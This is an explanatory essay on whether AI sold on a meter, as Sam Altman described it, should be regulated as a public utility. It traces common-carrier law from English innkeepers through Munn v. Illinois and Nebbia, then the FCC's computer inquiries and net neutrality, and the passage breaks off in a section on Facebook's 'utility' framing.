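# If AI is sold as a utility, should it be regulated as a public utility?

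## What did Altman say, and what would utility regulation involve?

A public utility is a business, such as an electricity or water supplier, that has special legal duties because the public depends on it. For example, it may have to charge controlled prices and serve everyone. In the United States, state public utility commissions oversee many utilities. According to CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators*, by researchers at New York University, these commissions set the prices that regulated utilities can charge, approve their infrastructure upgrades and make rules for how they operate.

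AI companies do not have that status. People began asking more often whether they should after March 2026, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said he foresaw intelligence becoming a utility like electricity or water. That comparison can mean several things, only one of which concerns the law.

### The remark

Altman was speaking on March 11 at an infrastructure summit that the asset manager BlackRock held in Washington, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*. His interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, runs BlackRock's infrastructure investment business and, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out, sits on OpenAI's board. So this was a friendly conversation about investment, not a policy hearing. OpenAI had raised $110 billion about two weeks earlier, and Ogunlesi wanted Altman to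 explain what the money was for and why he so often equated computing power with revenue.

According to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman said that the business of OpenAI and every other AI model provider would "look like selling tokens." A token is the small unit of text or other data by which AI companies measure use; in English text it averages about three-quarters of a word. He said that tokens would cost more from a bigger model, and that an answer would cost more if it took more reasoning (the working that a model generates before it replies). Some customers would keep a model running in the background all the time, while others would pay less and use it only when needed. A few might someday spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem.

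Altman then said, "we see a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water." He said people would buy it from OpenAI "on a meter" and "use it for whatever they want to use it for."

Much of this describes how OpenAI already charges its business customers. Its rate card lists separate prices for input tokens (what the customer sends) and output tokens (what the model generates). GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. If a company sends a contract of 20,000 tokens and gets back a review of 2,000 tokens, Astra costs 20 cents for the input and 10 cents for the output, or 30 cents in all. Luna costs 0.3 cents. A higher reasoning setting doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens. If the same review took 10,000 output tokens, the Astra bill would rise to 70 cents. OpenAI's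 *GPT-6 Astra* page lists slower processing options at half the standard rate and fast mode at double.

The comparison with electricity is therefore accurate about billing but less accurate about the product. A kilowatt-hour is equally useful whichever power station generated it, but a token from Astra costs a hundred times as much as a token from Luna because customers expect better work from it. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, says in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that "customers do not buy tokens for their own sake." They want finished work, and Friar thinks the right measure is the cost of a successful result, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking.

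Most individual ChatGPT users do not pay metered rates, since subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, but that may change. Briefly's *OpenAI is rethinking ChatGPT pricing* quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who likened an unlimited AI plan to "an unlimited electricity plan" and suggested that it "just doesn't make sense."

### Shortage, abundance and the meter

Altman spent the rest of his answer arguing for building more data centers to "just flood the market." He said that demand keeps climbing and that OpenAI has to commit to infrastructure long before the revenue arrives. If it builds too little, he said, it may have nothing to sell, or the price may get so high that AI "kind of goes to rich people." Society may also make "central planning decisions" about which uses deserve the limited supply, and he thinks such decisions "almost always go badly."

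This is close to the opposite of a request for regulation. Altman treated high prices as a result of scarcity that more supply would fix, and he treated public allocation as one of the bad outcomes. The argument also suits a company that earns more when it has more computing power to sell. But utility regulation can also help increase supply. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, notes that lawmakers have often used utility law to speed up construction and extend a service across a whole territory. In *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), he counts building infrastructure at scale among the law's traditional goals, alongside preventing monopoly abuses.

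Altman's description of a meter is also in tension with his statement, minutes earlier, that OpenAI wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter." He borrowed the phrase from the energy industry and admitted that it "didn't quite work" there. He had been more confident the previous summer. Lichtenberg (2025), in *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*, quoted him telling a Federal Reserve conference that the AI industry looked "about to deliver" on the promise, because the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years.

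Taken literally, the two ideas conflict, because a seller wouldn't measure the use of something too cheap to meter, and OpenAI's business depends on measuring it. They fit together better if "too cheap to meter" just means very cheap per unit. At the summit Altman said that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in roughly 16 months. But he also expected customers to spend far more in total, because they would give AI more work and harder problems, so their bills could rise even as the unit price falls.

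Altman returned to the remark a few weeks later in a video interview with the news site Axios. The interview accompanied a set of OpenAI policy proposals, which he compared to the New Deal, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Asked how utility pricing would work, he replied, "I didn't necessarily mean that about pricing." In the transcript, Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, he compared AI to electricity. A household plugs in an oven, a computer or a toy without thinking about the power station, and AI would likewise run in the background and connect to many products. He still expected bills to depend on use, so a customer who used AI heavily, or "at high levels of intelligence," would have a higher bill that month.

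### What he said about rules

Altman discussed public control in a separate part of the summit conversation, when Ogunlesi asked him about his earlier comment on autocratic and democratic AI. Altman replied that he believed in capitalism and thought governments should not interfere too much, but that AI was an exceptional case in which society had a legitimate interest. He said AI companies were moving into "a sort of critical infrastructure role" and should have "a real voice" because they understand the technology and its limits. But he said the rules should come from society through the democratic process, which he hoped would run a little faster.

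In the interview, Altman did not say what the rules should contain, and he did not propose price control or a duty to serve every customer. His examples were areas where AI is not ready for use and areas where it could cause great harm, which concern safety more than economic regulation.

OpenAI had used similar language before. In 2024 its executives called AI "critical infrastructure" but carefully avoided the phrase "public infrastructure." Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"* (2024) predicted that either phrase would encourage demands for regulation or government control.

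### Three claims in one word

It helps to separate three claims that people make when they call AI a utility.

In the commercial sense, AI is a utility when companies sell it continuously and charge for it by use. Altman's sentence most plainly describes this arrangement, which already exists for business customers. It has no legal consequence by itself. A filling station meters the gasoline it sells but is not a public utility, while some households in England pay a heavily regulated company a fixed charge for unmetered water.

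Another claim, which OpenAI has made repeatedly, is that AI is essential, or soon will be, so people without it will be at a serious disadvantage. Altman wrote that access to AI might eventually be something "we consider a fundamental human right," in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*. The company has argued for a "Right to AI" in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, which likens AI to electricity as a basic building block of life. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that everyone should be able to use AI "as much as they need." By September, Altman was telling governments that refusing AI would be about as bad an idea as refusing electricity (IANS, *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity*, 2026).

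If AI is essential, the public has reason to care who gets it and at what price. But governments can act on that concern in many ways, including giving poorer customers money, offering a public service or leaving the matter to competition. According to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, OpenAI used its April 2026 policy paper to ask policymakers to view access to AI as they once viewed access to electricity and the internet, and to subsidize it.

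The remaining claim, which Altman did not make, is that AI companies should have the legal duties of a public utility. Showing that AI is sold by the meter and has important uses is not enough to support it, because the law has also considered features such as weak competition and a supplier's power over its customers.

Public ownership is also different from utility regulation. A government can own part of a company without controlling its prices, and American regulators control the prices of many privately owned utilities. Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, asked in The Sun Daily's *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026) whether AI firms might become "quasi-utilities," but the proposals he discussed would have the US government take shares in them.

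### Who took up the remark

Many early reactions were about the meter and who would own it. AJ Dellinger wrote in Gizmodo the day after the summit that the remark brought to mind someone unable to pay their "intelligence bill," and linked it to OpenAI's earlier comments about a government backstop for its investments. On the political right, The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) highlighted the warning that scarce AI would go to the rich, and noted that the flood of supply would seemingly come through OpenAI.

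The clip spread again on X in late May. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* (2026) reported that supporters thought it sensibly described a business in which developers plug into someone else's models, while critics worried that a few companies would control access to advanced reasoning and offer better versions to those who could pay. Around the same time, OpenAI's Chris Lehane was still using the comparison, telling Axios (2026) that AI was becoming "a utility for intelligence" that should be accessible, cheap and abundant. By August the remark had reached the utility trade press, in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (2026).

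People were arguing for regulation before Altman's remark. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in July 2025, called for utility regulation and a public jobs program. It opened with dangerous model capabilities and the threat to people's livelihoods, and its argument did not involve billing. Sitaraman opened his October 2026 essay with Altman's words, but he had reached his position earlier. He and the law professor Tejas Narechania circulated a draft of *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* in 2023 and published it the next year (Narechania and Sitaraman 2024). Altman gave these writers a convenient quotation, but their case does not depend on what he meant by it.

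### The duties, and where they might apply

Utility regulation has never been a single package. As Sitaraman explains, lawmakers adapted it to each industry, and railroads, telephone companies and banks all came under versions of it. Four duties matter most for the debate about AI:

- Under rate regulation, a public body sets or approves a company's prices, usually so that the company can recover its allowed costs and earn an allowed return on its investment.
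- A duty to serve obliges a company to supply anyone in its service area who meets reasonable terms.
- A neutrality rule bans unjustified differences in price, speed or quality between similar customers, including the company's own products.
- Structural separation keeps a company in one line of business out of another that depends on it, as when a railroad may not own the mines whose coal it carries.

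The draft by Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) also covered rules to make rival systems work together and limits on who may enter a market. A legislature could adopt one of these tools without the others. For example, it could require equal treatment of customers but not regulate prices.

It would also have to decide which businesses to cover, because AI spans several industries. Writers on the subject usually divide it into four layers. The bottom layer is the specialized chips that do the calculations. Cloud computing companies put those chips in data centers and rent out access to them. Developers use that computing power to train and run foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that customers can adapt to many tasks. The top layer is applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, which are the products most people use.

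The metered service Altman described belongs to the foundation model layer, where OpenAI sells tokens to other businesses. But OpenAI also sells an application, ChatGPT, and at the summit Altman described its work on data centers and its own chip. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that parts of the stack are highly concentrated, both within single layers and across them. A rule for one layer can therefore affect a company's business in another. For example, if OpenAI had to treat all buyers of its models equally, the rule would apply to the terms on which it supplies those models to ChatGPT.

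## What makes a business a public utility in law?

How a company bills its customers does not determine whether it has any of these duties, as gasoline and unmetered water show. Fire insurance has no meter either, yet the U.S. Supreme Court upheld state control of premiums in 1914, as it later noted in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934).

A company's description of itself doesn't determine whether it is a public utility either. In the most important early case, the owners of a Chicago grain warehouse regarded it as an ordinary private business, but the Supreme Court still let Illinois cap their prices. Likewise, OpenAI could not avoid utility status just by denying that it is a utility.

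American courts spent more than half a century trying to work out which facts do count. They started from much older English law.

### Innkeepers, carriers and wharves

English judges created the oldest of these duties. *Off the Rails* (Ray, 2024), a legal history of common carriers, begins with a ferryman on the River Humber who overloaded his boat in 1348, killing a customer's horse. Under the rules of the time, the royal courts should have dismissed the claim because the horse's owner had no sealed contract and the ferryman had used no force, but the judges held the ferryman liable. Later courts extended the idea to people in "public callings," such as surgeons, smiths, tailors, innkeepers and carriers. Judges treated an offer of such work to the general public, which lawyers call "holding out," as a promise to do the work with care.

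For innkeepers and carriers, holding out also came to create a duty to serve. An innkeeper who hung out a sign had in effect promised to lodge any traveler, and a traveler turned away without good reason could sue. In an English case of 1835, an innkeeper refused a man who arrived after midnight on a Sunday. The court rejected the late hour as an excuse because travelers most need an inn late at night. But a Georgia court held in 1849 that a health resort was not an inn, since its guests came for a season and could arrange terms in advance.

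These special duties faded for tailors and surgeons but survived for inns and carriers. Ray argues that this was because judges worried about travelers and customers who had handed over their goods, who were easy to exploit. Competition made no difference. Ray found no evidence that the law ever excused an innkeeper from these duties because there was another inn nearby.

Another line of English cases did depend on a lack of alternatives. Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, wrote that the owner of a private wharf could charge whatever customers would pay. But if every ship had to use one public wharf, because it was the only one in the port or the only one with a license, its charges had to be reasonable. Such a wharf was "affected with a public interest." In 1810 English judges applied this principle to the London Dock Company, whose warehouses were the only place in the port where importers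 could store certain wines before paying duty.

### Grain elevators

Hale's phrase became central to American law through the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Munn v. Illinois*. The case concerned Chicago's grain elevators, tall warehouses that took in grain from railroad cars and loaded it onto ships. In 1871 Illinois capped their charges at two cents a bushel for the first 30 days and half a cent for each 15 days after that. It also required a license and a $10,000 bond, and banned discrimination between customers. The firm of Munn & Scott, which had built its elevator in 1862 with its own money, ignored the cap, did not get a license, and was fined $100. According to the dissenting judge, the firm had been charging the same sums for shorter periods (20 days and then 10), so the law cut the price of storing a bushel for 60 days from four cents to three.

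Munn & Scott argued that the law took their property without due process, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids. They lost 7–2 on March 1, 1877, according to a case summary from Oxford University Press.

Chief Justice Waite reasoned that governments had fixed the charges of ferrymen, bakers, innkeepers and cab drivers for centuries, and nobody had thought that this alone deprived them of property. He then adopted Hale's principle in broad terms, writing that property acquires a public interest "when used in a manner to make it of public consequence." The elevators qualified because the grain of seven or eight western states had to pass through them on its way east. Nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen elevators and agreed on prices every year, so Waite thought the elevators might be a "virtual" monopoly.

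Waite added that these facts, rather than the label in the Illinois constitution, made the business public. In his view, the state could regulate the industry even though it was new and growing fast, no earlier statute was quite like this one, and the owners had built before the law existed. If legislators abused this power, he thought voters should remove them from office and judges should not intervene.

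Justice Field's dissent argued that this was too broad. A legislature could declare a tailor's shop a "public workshop," he wrote, but the shop would still be private, because "there is no magic in the language." He thought the public had a far greater interest in housing than in grain storage, so the majority's reasoning would let a state fix every rent. Field read Hale as referring only to property that the owner had dedicated to public use or that came with a special privilege from the government.

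He had found a real problem, because Waite's general statement would cover almost any large business, while the facts described a bottleneck that shippers could not avoid. Later decisions did not settle whether the general statement or the bottleneck mattered. In 1894 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a similar law in North Dakota, even though about 600 elevators stood along a single railroad and the owner who sued had two competitors at the same station. The Court read that law as applying to people who stored other people's grain, not to someone who built an elevator only for his own. In the 1914 insurance case, the Court relied on the almost universal need for fire insurance and on the insurers' habit of charging from an agreed schedule.

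### The attempt at a list

By the 1920s the Court wanted firmer limits, and a 1920 Kansas law gave it the chance to set them. The law declared food, clothing, fuel and transport to be affected with a public interest, and it gave a special industrial court the power to settle labor disputes in those businesses by fixing wages. The industrial court ordered the Charles Wolff Packing Company, a small meatpacker with 300 employees, to raise its pay by a total of more than $400 a week, although the company had lost $100,000 the year before.

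In *Wolff Packing Co. v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company. Chief Justice Taft sorted the businesses with a public interest into three classes:

- businesses that operate under a government grant carrying a duty to serve the public, such as railroads and public utilities
- a few occupations that the law had treated as exceptional since early times, such as inns, cabs and gristmills
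- businesses that began as private but came to have a peculiarly close relation to the public, such as the Chicago elevators

Nearly every dispute was about the last class. Taft said that most businesses in it provided an indispensable service and exposed the public to the risk of exorbitant charges and arbitrary control. Meatpacking did not seem to fit that description, since nationwide competition set its prices. He also said that making things and selling them to the public was not enough, and that nobody since the adoption of the Constitution had supposed a state could set the prices of the butcher, the baker or the wood chopper. A legislature's declaration that a business had changed its character was "not conclusive," so judges would examine the facts themselves.

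Taft admitted that it was very difficult to state a working rule. He did not decide whether food preparation belonged on the list, because compulsory wage-setting would have gone too far even if it did. Judges could therefore use the list to overturn economic regulation without legislators knowing in advance how to avoid this. Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court used that power to strike down a New York law that capped the resale price of theater tickets. It held that calling a business "quasi-public" might justify some regulation of its conduct but not control of its prices.

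### Milk

The list lasted eleven years. In 1932 New York's dairy farmers were selling milk for much less than it cost to produce. After an investigation of nearly a year, in which it heard 254 witnesses, a legislative committee blamed surplus milk and destructive price-cutting among distributors. The state created a Milk Control Board, which set the store price at nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, in effect giving the bread away, and a court convicted him of selling milk below the set price.

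Nebbia relied on the list in his defense, arguing that a state could fix prices only for a public utility, a monopoly or a business that held a government franchise, and that milk was none of these. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that milk was none of these but ruled against him by five votes to four. Justice Roberts wrote that there was "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest, a phrase that he said meant only that the state had an adequate reason to control an industry for the public good. Price control, like any other regulation, was constitutional unless it was arbitrary, discriminatory or plainly irrelevant to a policy that the legislature was free to pursue. He reinterpreted the Chicago case in the same way, and cited North Dakota's competing grain elevators as proof that the power to control prices had never depended on monopoly.

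Before *Nebbia*, courts treated whether a state could control a business's prices and whether that business was a public utility as the same question. Since *Nebbia*, a state may control the price of milk even though milk is not a public utility. So the fact that AI companies compete with each other, or hold no franchise, may be a good policy reason not to regulate their prices, but it is a weak constitutional objection.

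### Permission without obligation

*Nebbia* allows but does not require legislatures to act. A legislature has to pass a statute that names the businesses, states their duties and assigns an agency to enforce them, because no court will impose price control on AI just because it has become important. Congress has been slow to pass such statutes for digital industries, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They argue that the federal government keeps stretching laws written for other industries instead of passing laws suited to new technologies, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency.

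Common carriers are an old exception. Ray points out that their duty to serve comes from judge-made law, so a customer can sue a carrier for refusing service even if no statute applies. If a court decided that some AI service was a common carrier in this traditional sense, its customers could do the same.

*Nebbia* also addressed only the constitutional objection that regulation takes property or liberty without due process. Regulators still may not set rates so low as to confiscate a company's investment, and freedom of speech separately limits what they can require. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 restricting how large social media companies could remove users or posts, and both states justified the laws by comparing the companies to common carriers. One federal appeals court said that a state could not turn the companies into common carriers by declaring them so, which is close to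 what Field had said about tailors. Another upheld the Texas law. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back without addressing the common carrier argument. An AI company that resisted a duty to serve might claim that choosing what its model will write is also protected speech.

### Who should be covered now

The Constitution no longer determines which businesses are utilities, so writers disagree about which ones lawmakers and judges should treat that way. Sitaraman, who gives the broadest account, says that the test was never mechanical and that the industries under utility law shared a family resemblance. Besides railroads and banks, they included slaughterhouses, property insurers and blacksmiths who shod horses. A business did not need every feature the others had, but several features recur.

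One feature that can make a business a public utility in law is that it supplies an input to many other activities, as a railroad does for farmers and factories. Whether an AI company has this feature depends on how many other businesses now build on its models or rely on them for daily work.

Another is that the business provides a service rather than a good. Customers can't trade a service as they can a good, and Sitaraman thinks this gives the provider a kind of power over them. Proprietary AI models fit this description better than models that developers can download. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that developers can reach a proprietary model only through the company's own interface, but can often download other models from an online hub and run or modify copies themselves. A developer with a copy is more like someone who has bought a generator than one who buys electricity, because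 the provider can't later raise the price or cut off the supply.

Sitaraman also looks for conditions besides natural monopoly that weaken competition. A service may become more valuable as more people use it, as a telephone network does. Customers may find it too hard to switch, or a firm may have an effective monopoly over only some of its customers. Or companies in the same business may need to connect with each other, as postal services in different countries do. For AI, this would mean asking how hard it is for a customer to move its work to another model, and whether a model improves because more people use it.

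Ray rejects this kind of multi-factor approach for common carriers because it gives inconsistent results. He wants to return to two tests that courts used before 1868. Under the older test, a business is a common carrier if it holds itself out to the public and transports people or physical goods. Under the second test, a business is a common carrier if it has accepted something only a government can give, such as a legal monopoly, the use of public rights-of-way or the power to take land for a network. Railroads meet both tests, while water and telegraph companies meet only the second. Ray thinks social media companies meet neither.

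An AI model would probably fail the transport test. In 1894 the Supreme Court held that a telegraph company was not a common carrier of this kind, partly because nobody can embezzle a message as they could a parcel. The text that passes between a customer and a chatbot is similar to a telegraph message. The outcome of the government privileges test is harder to predict. Ray counts public funding as a privilege, so the outcome could depend on what help an AI company had received from the state. It might also differ between a company that only develops models and one that runs power lines to its own data centers.

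Other judges and scholars use holding out as the only test and don't require the business to transport anything. They would ask whether an AI company sells to anyone who accepts its standard terms or chooses its customers one by one. This test seems too easy to meet, since nearly every shop is open to the public. It may also be too easy to escape, because a company could reserve the right to refuse anyone and then say it never offered to serve everyone.

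Another account depends on market power, meaning whether customers have a realistic alternative if a company raises its prices or refuses to deal with them. The answer could differ for chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Texas took this approach in its social media law, which called the largest platforms common carriers because of their market dominance. Ray thinks the test rests on a misreading of Hale, whose public wharves stood on property that belonged to the king. Market power also doesn't fully explain the history, since innkeepers had to take in travelers even when they had rivals, and North Dakota's grain elevators were regulated although they competed keenly. But it is still a good reason to control prices in particular, because competition already does much to restrain them where customers can easily switch.

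These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ray's is for judges and Sitaraman's is for legislators. Judges would apply Ray's rule without a statute, and it could take away some of a company's constitutional rights, so it has to be narrow and predictable. Legislators can study an industry, write definitions and change them later. Someone could consistently think that no court should declare a model provider a common carrier today and that Congress should give it some of a common carrier's duties by statute.

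### Different duties for different industries

Establishing that AI resembles a utility would not settle what the law should require. Taft wrote in 1923 that the proper regulation of an inn or a cab system might differ widely from that of a railroad. Sitaraman stresses that lawmakers fitted regulatory tools to each industry. They also had several purposes in mind.

Sitaraman groups those purposes under three headings. Industrial policy includes building a reliable, integrated system and preventing destructive competition. Fair commercial practice means stopping high prices, poor service and favoritism. The social goals include universal access and keeping private wealth from dominating a democracy. Many of the protections are for other businesses rather than households, since a factory is easier to finance if its owner can count on fair freight rates. He thinks this mixture explains why some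 people see the field as a way to fight monopoly while others see it as a favor to the companies.

Price regulation can also serve opposite purposes. Illinois capped grain elevator charges to protect farmers and shippers from high prices, while New York set a minimum price for milk to protect farmers from low ones. A customer worried about the cost of AI would welcome a cap like Illinois's but be hurt by a minimum price like New York's.

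The Illinois constitution required railroads to deliver grain to any elevator their tracks could reach, so a railroad could not deprive an elevator of business by refusing to connect with it. According to the brief Waite quoted in *Munn*, public policy also kept the railroads from running elevators themselves. Illinois therefore applied a price cap, a neutrality rule, a connection rule and something like structural separation to a single trade, each to prevent a different abuse.

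Recent proposals for AI also vary by layer. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* describes a neutrality rule for companies that sell outside developers access to their models. For cloud computing, Vanderbilt University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists more measures, including structural separation, neutrality, rules to make rival systems work together and designation as critical infrastructure.

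## What happened when earlier computing services were called utilities?

People have compared computing to a utility since the early 1960s, and American regulators and courts have never imposed a utility's duties on a computing service just because someone called it a utility. But the government did regulate the telephone lines that early computing services depended on, and this helped those services grow.

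### The computer utility

In a 1961 talk for the centennial of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, John McCarthy, who had helped found the field of artificial intelligence, said that "computing may someday be organized as a public utility," as the telephone system was. Computers were then so expensive that few organizations owned one. McCarthy wanted many people to share a large machine, which would switch between their jobs so quickly that each person seemed to have it to themselves. They would connect from terminals over telephone lines and pay for the capacity they used.

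Douglas Parkhill developed the idea in a 1966 book, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*, which compared the new business with electricity supply and considered both public and private ownership. By then, General Electric and other companies were selling time on shared computers.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, opened an inquiry the same year. Samet, writing during the inquiry, said it began because the FCC had recognized that communications and computer services were converging. Telephone companies were installing computers to route calls. Computing companies were using telephone lines to reach their customers, and some also passed messages between customers, much as a telegraph company did.

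The FCC therefore had to decide whether to regulate computing companies the way it regulated telephone companies, and whether to let telephone companies sell computing. People worried more about telephone companies selling computing. The advocacy group Public Knowledge describes "a real fear" at the time that dominant telephone companies would maneuver their way into data processing.

In 1971, in a decision now known as Computer I, the FCC found that data processing was competitive and that new firms could enter easily, so it saw no need to control the industry's prices. It continued to regulate communications services, in which the computer only helped to move messages, but not data processing services, in which the computer did calculations or managed records. Many services did both, and the FCC would classify these by their main purpose. For example, a stock-control system that also let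 branches send each other notes would probably count as data processing.

The FCC let telephone companies sell data processing only through a separate company with its own accounts, officers, staff and computers, but it exempted the smallest carriers. This structural separation was meant to protect both telephone customers and independent computing firms. Without it, a telephone company could buy a computer for $10 million and charge $4 million of that to its telephone business. Telephone customers, who had no other supplier, would pay the $4 million through their bills, and the company could then sell computing for less than its rivals' costs. The largest telephone company, AT&T, could hardly enter the market because a 1956 antitrust settlement confined it to regulated communications.

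### Basic and enhanced services

The 1971 test soon became hard to apply. Terminals acquired their own processors, and computers inside the network began to store and reformat data as well as route it, so more and more services combined communication with data processing. In 1980 the FCC replaced the test in a decision known as Computer II. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) explains that the 1971 decision had tried to separate the computers that ran the network from those at the ends of telephone lines. The 1980 decision instead divided the services that customers bought.

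A *basic* service moved a customer's information from one place to another without changing it. The telephone company could use computers to do this, as long as the customer got only transmission. A service sold over telephone lines was *enhanced* if its computers did any of the following:

- changed the format, content or code of the customer's information
- gave the customer additional, different or restructured information
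- let the customer interact with stored information

Any service that went beyond basic transmission counted as enhanced, including voice mail and searchable databases. The FCC therefore no longer had to weigh the two parts of a mixed service.

The FCC kept basic services under common-carrier regulation but not enhanced services. However, a telephone company that owned its lines and sold enhanced services had to offer the basic transmission separately, on the same terms to its rivals as to itself. AT&T had to put its enhanced services in a separate subsidiary. In 1986, in Computer III, the FCC began to replace the subsidiary requirement with rules about equal connection to the network, but it kept the distinction between basic and enhanced services.

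Congress wrote much the same distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996 under new names. *Telecommunications* means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An *information service* uses telecommunications to offer a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information". A company is a common carrier under the Act only to the extent that it sells telecommunications to the public. The FCC then ruled that the services it had called enhanced were information services, according to the headings of an article by Esbin.

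The computer utility never became a public utility in law. It faded as a business for a time, because computers became small and cheap enough for customers to buy their own. Cloud computing revived the idea in the 2000s. Providers again charged by use, without taking on a utility's duties.

### How telephone regulation helped

The FCC decided not to regulate computing, but it did set rules for access to the telephone network. Early internet providers could not build their own wires to every home, so they depended on telephone companies that might also become their competitors. In a short summary forwarded to a mailing list for network engineers (Lesher, 2001, *SBC Contract Post (fwd)*), Cannon explains that the FCC's rules gave these providers rights to the telephone network because the providers depended on a monopoly.

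A small internet provider could order telephone lines, connect them to its own modems and sell access to anyone who called. The telephone company could not turn it away to protect a service of its own. In 1983, the FCC had also exempted enhanced services from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. Many Americans could therefore stay online for hours for the price of a local call, which often added nothing to the monthly line charge.

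Modems also depended on an earlier ruling. AT&T had long prevented customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its network, but in 1968 the FCC ruled against it in a case about a device called the Carterfone. *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, which Lawrence wrote in early 2024 as policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, reports that the number of telephone equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. It also credits the change with bringing the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem.

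Cannon writes that the FCC may not have invented the internet, but its actions "certainly contributed to its success." That seems right, although cheaper computers and publicly funded research also mattered, and nobody can test what would have happened in the 1980s without the rules. The argument is strongest for dial-up internet access, because telephone companies could have made that business unworkable if they had been free to refuse lines or charge by the minute.

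### Broadband

Broadband made the old distinction between transmission and the services that ran over it much harder to apply. A dial-up customer bought a telephone line from one company and internet access from another, but a cable company sold transmission and internet access together. The cable company was a common carrier for the transmission only if that part counted as a telecommunications service, rather than as part of a single information service.

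In 2002 the FCC decided that cable internet was an information service, because customers got features such as email and web hosting along with the connection. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision 6–3 in *Brand X* (2005). The majority found the 1996 Act ambiguous and the FCC's reading reasonable. Justice Scalia, in dissent, compared the cable company to a pizzeria that delivers its pizzas and then denies that it offers delivery.

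Later that year the FCC gave telephone companies' broadband the same status and released the companies from the duty to sell broadband transmission separately to rival internet providers. In the subtitle of *Brand X and the Wireline Broadband Report and Order*, Rich called these two decisions the "beginning of the end" of the distinction between the two kinds of service.

The FCC still wanted some net neutrality rules for internet access, and in 2010 it adopted them without changing broadband's legal status. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the bans on blocking and unreasonable discrimination, ruling that they treated broadband companies as common carriers even though the FCC itself had said they were not.

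The FCC responded in 2015 by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service. It banned providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from charging websites for priority. But it chose not to set prices or make companies share their lines, so this version of common-carrier status left out much of traditional utility regulation. An appeals court upheld the order. The FCC reversed itself in 2017 after a change of president, and an appeals court upheld most of that decision too. The FCC restored common-carrier status in April 2024.

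On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 2024 order. The Supreme Court had ruled in June 2024 that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, without deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, so the Sixth Circuit could not follow the approach of *Brand X*. The FCC argued that an internet provider mostly moves other companies' content to and from its customers. The Sixth Circuit held that a provider offers an information service because it gives customers the capability to retrieve that content. The FCC therefore had no power under the Act to impose common-carrier duties on internet providers.

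Supporters of net neutrality often said that people now needed the internet as much as the telephone. The Sixth Circuit did not have to dispute this, because the case depended on the words of the 1996 Act. Congress could still make broadband a common-carrier service, and California and some other states have their own neutrality laws. The decision weakens the case for applying common-carrier duties to AI under the existing Act, since broadband is much closer than a chatbot to moving information unchanged.

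The history of broadband also makes the case for regulation less clear than the history of telephone service alone suggests. Online services kept growing after the FCC removed the older duties in 2005, and broadband providers did not start blocking websites widely after it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017. But the years after the repeal are a poor test of what companies would do without rules, because several states had their own laws and providers knew that a later FCC might restore the federal ones.

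### Facebook

In a 2006 interview republished by Fortune (2015), Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg said "we're a utility" and noted that two-thirds of the site's users visited it every day. He also said, "We don't want everyone," because the site was then for young people, so he clearly did not mean a utility with a duty to serve.

Facebook preferred the phrase "social utility" to "social network," and a Time interviewer asked Zuckerberg why. Years later, in a remark quoted on Time's technology site, he compared Facebook to electricity, which he said people soon stopped talking about because it was no longer new. Altman made a similar point to Axios about AI running unnoticed in the background.

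danah boyd, a social media researcher at Microsoft who spells her name without capitals, took the word more seriously in May 2010, during a dispute over Facebook's privacy settings. She had written a post criticizing the company, and many people thanked her for it. Most of them still had Facebook accounts, so she asked some of them why. As Boyd (2010), in *Facebook is trying to be a utility*, recounts, they felt they had to be there for work or to keep in touch with people they could not reach elsewhere.

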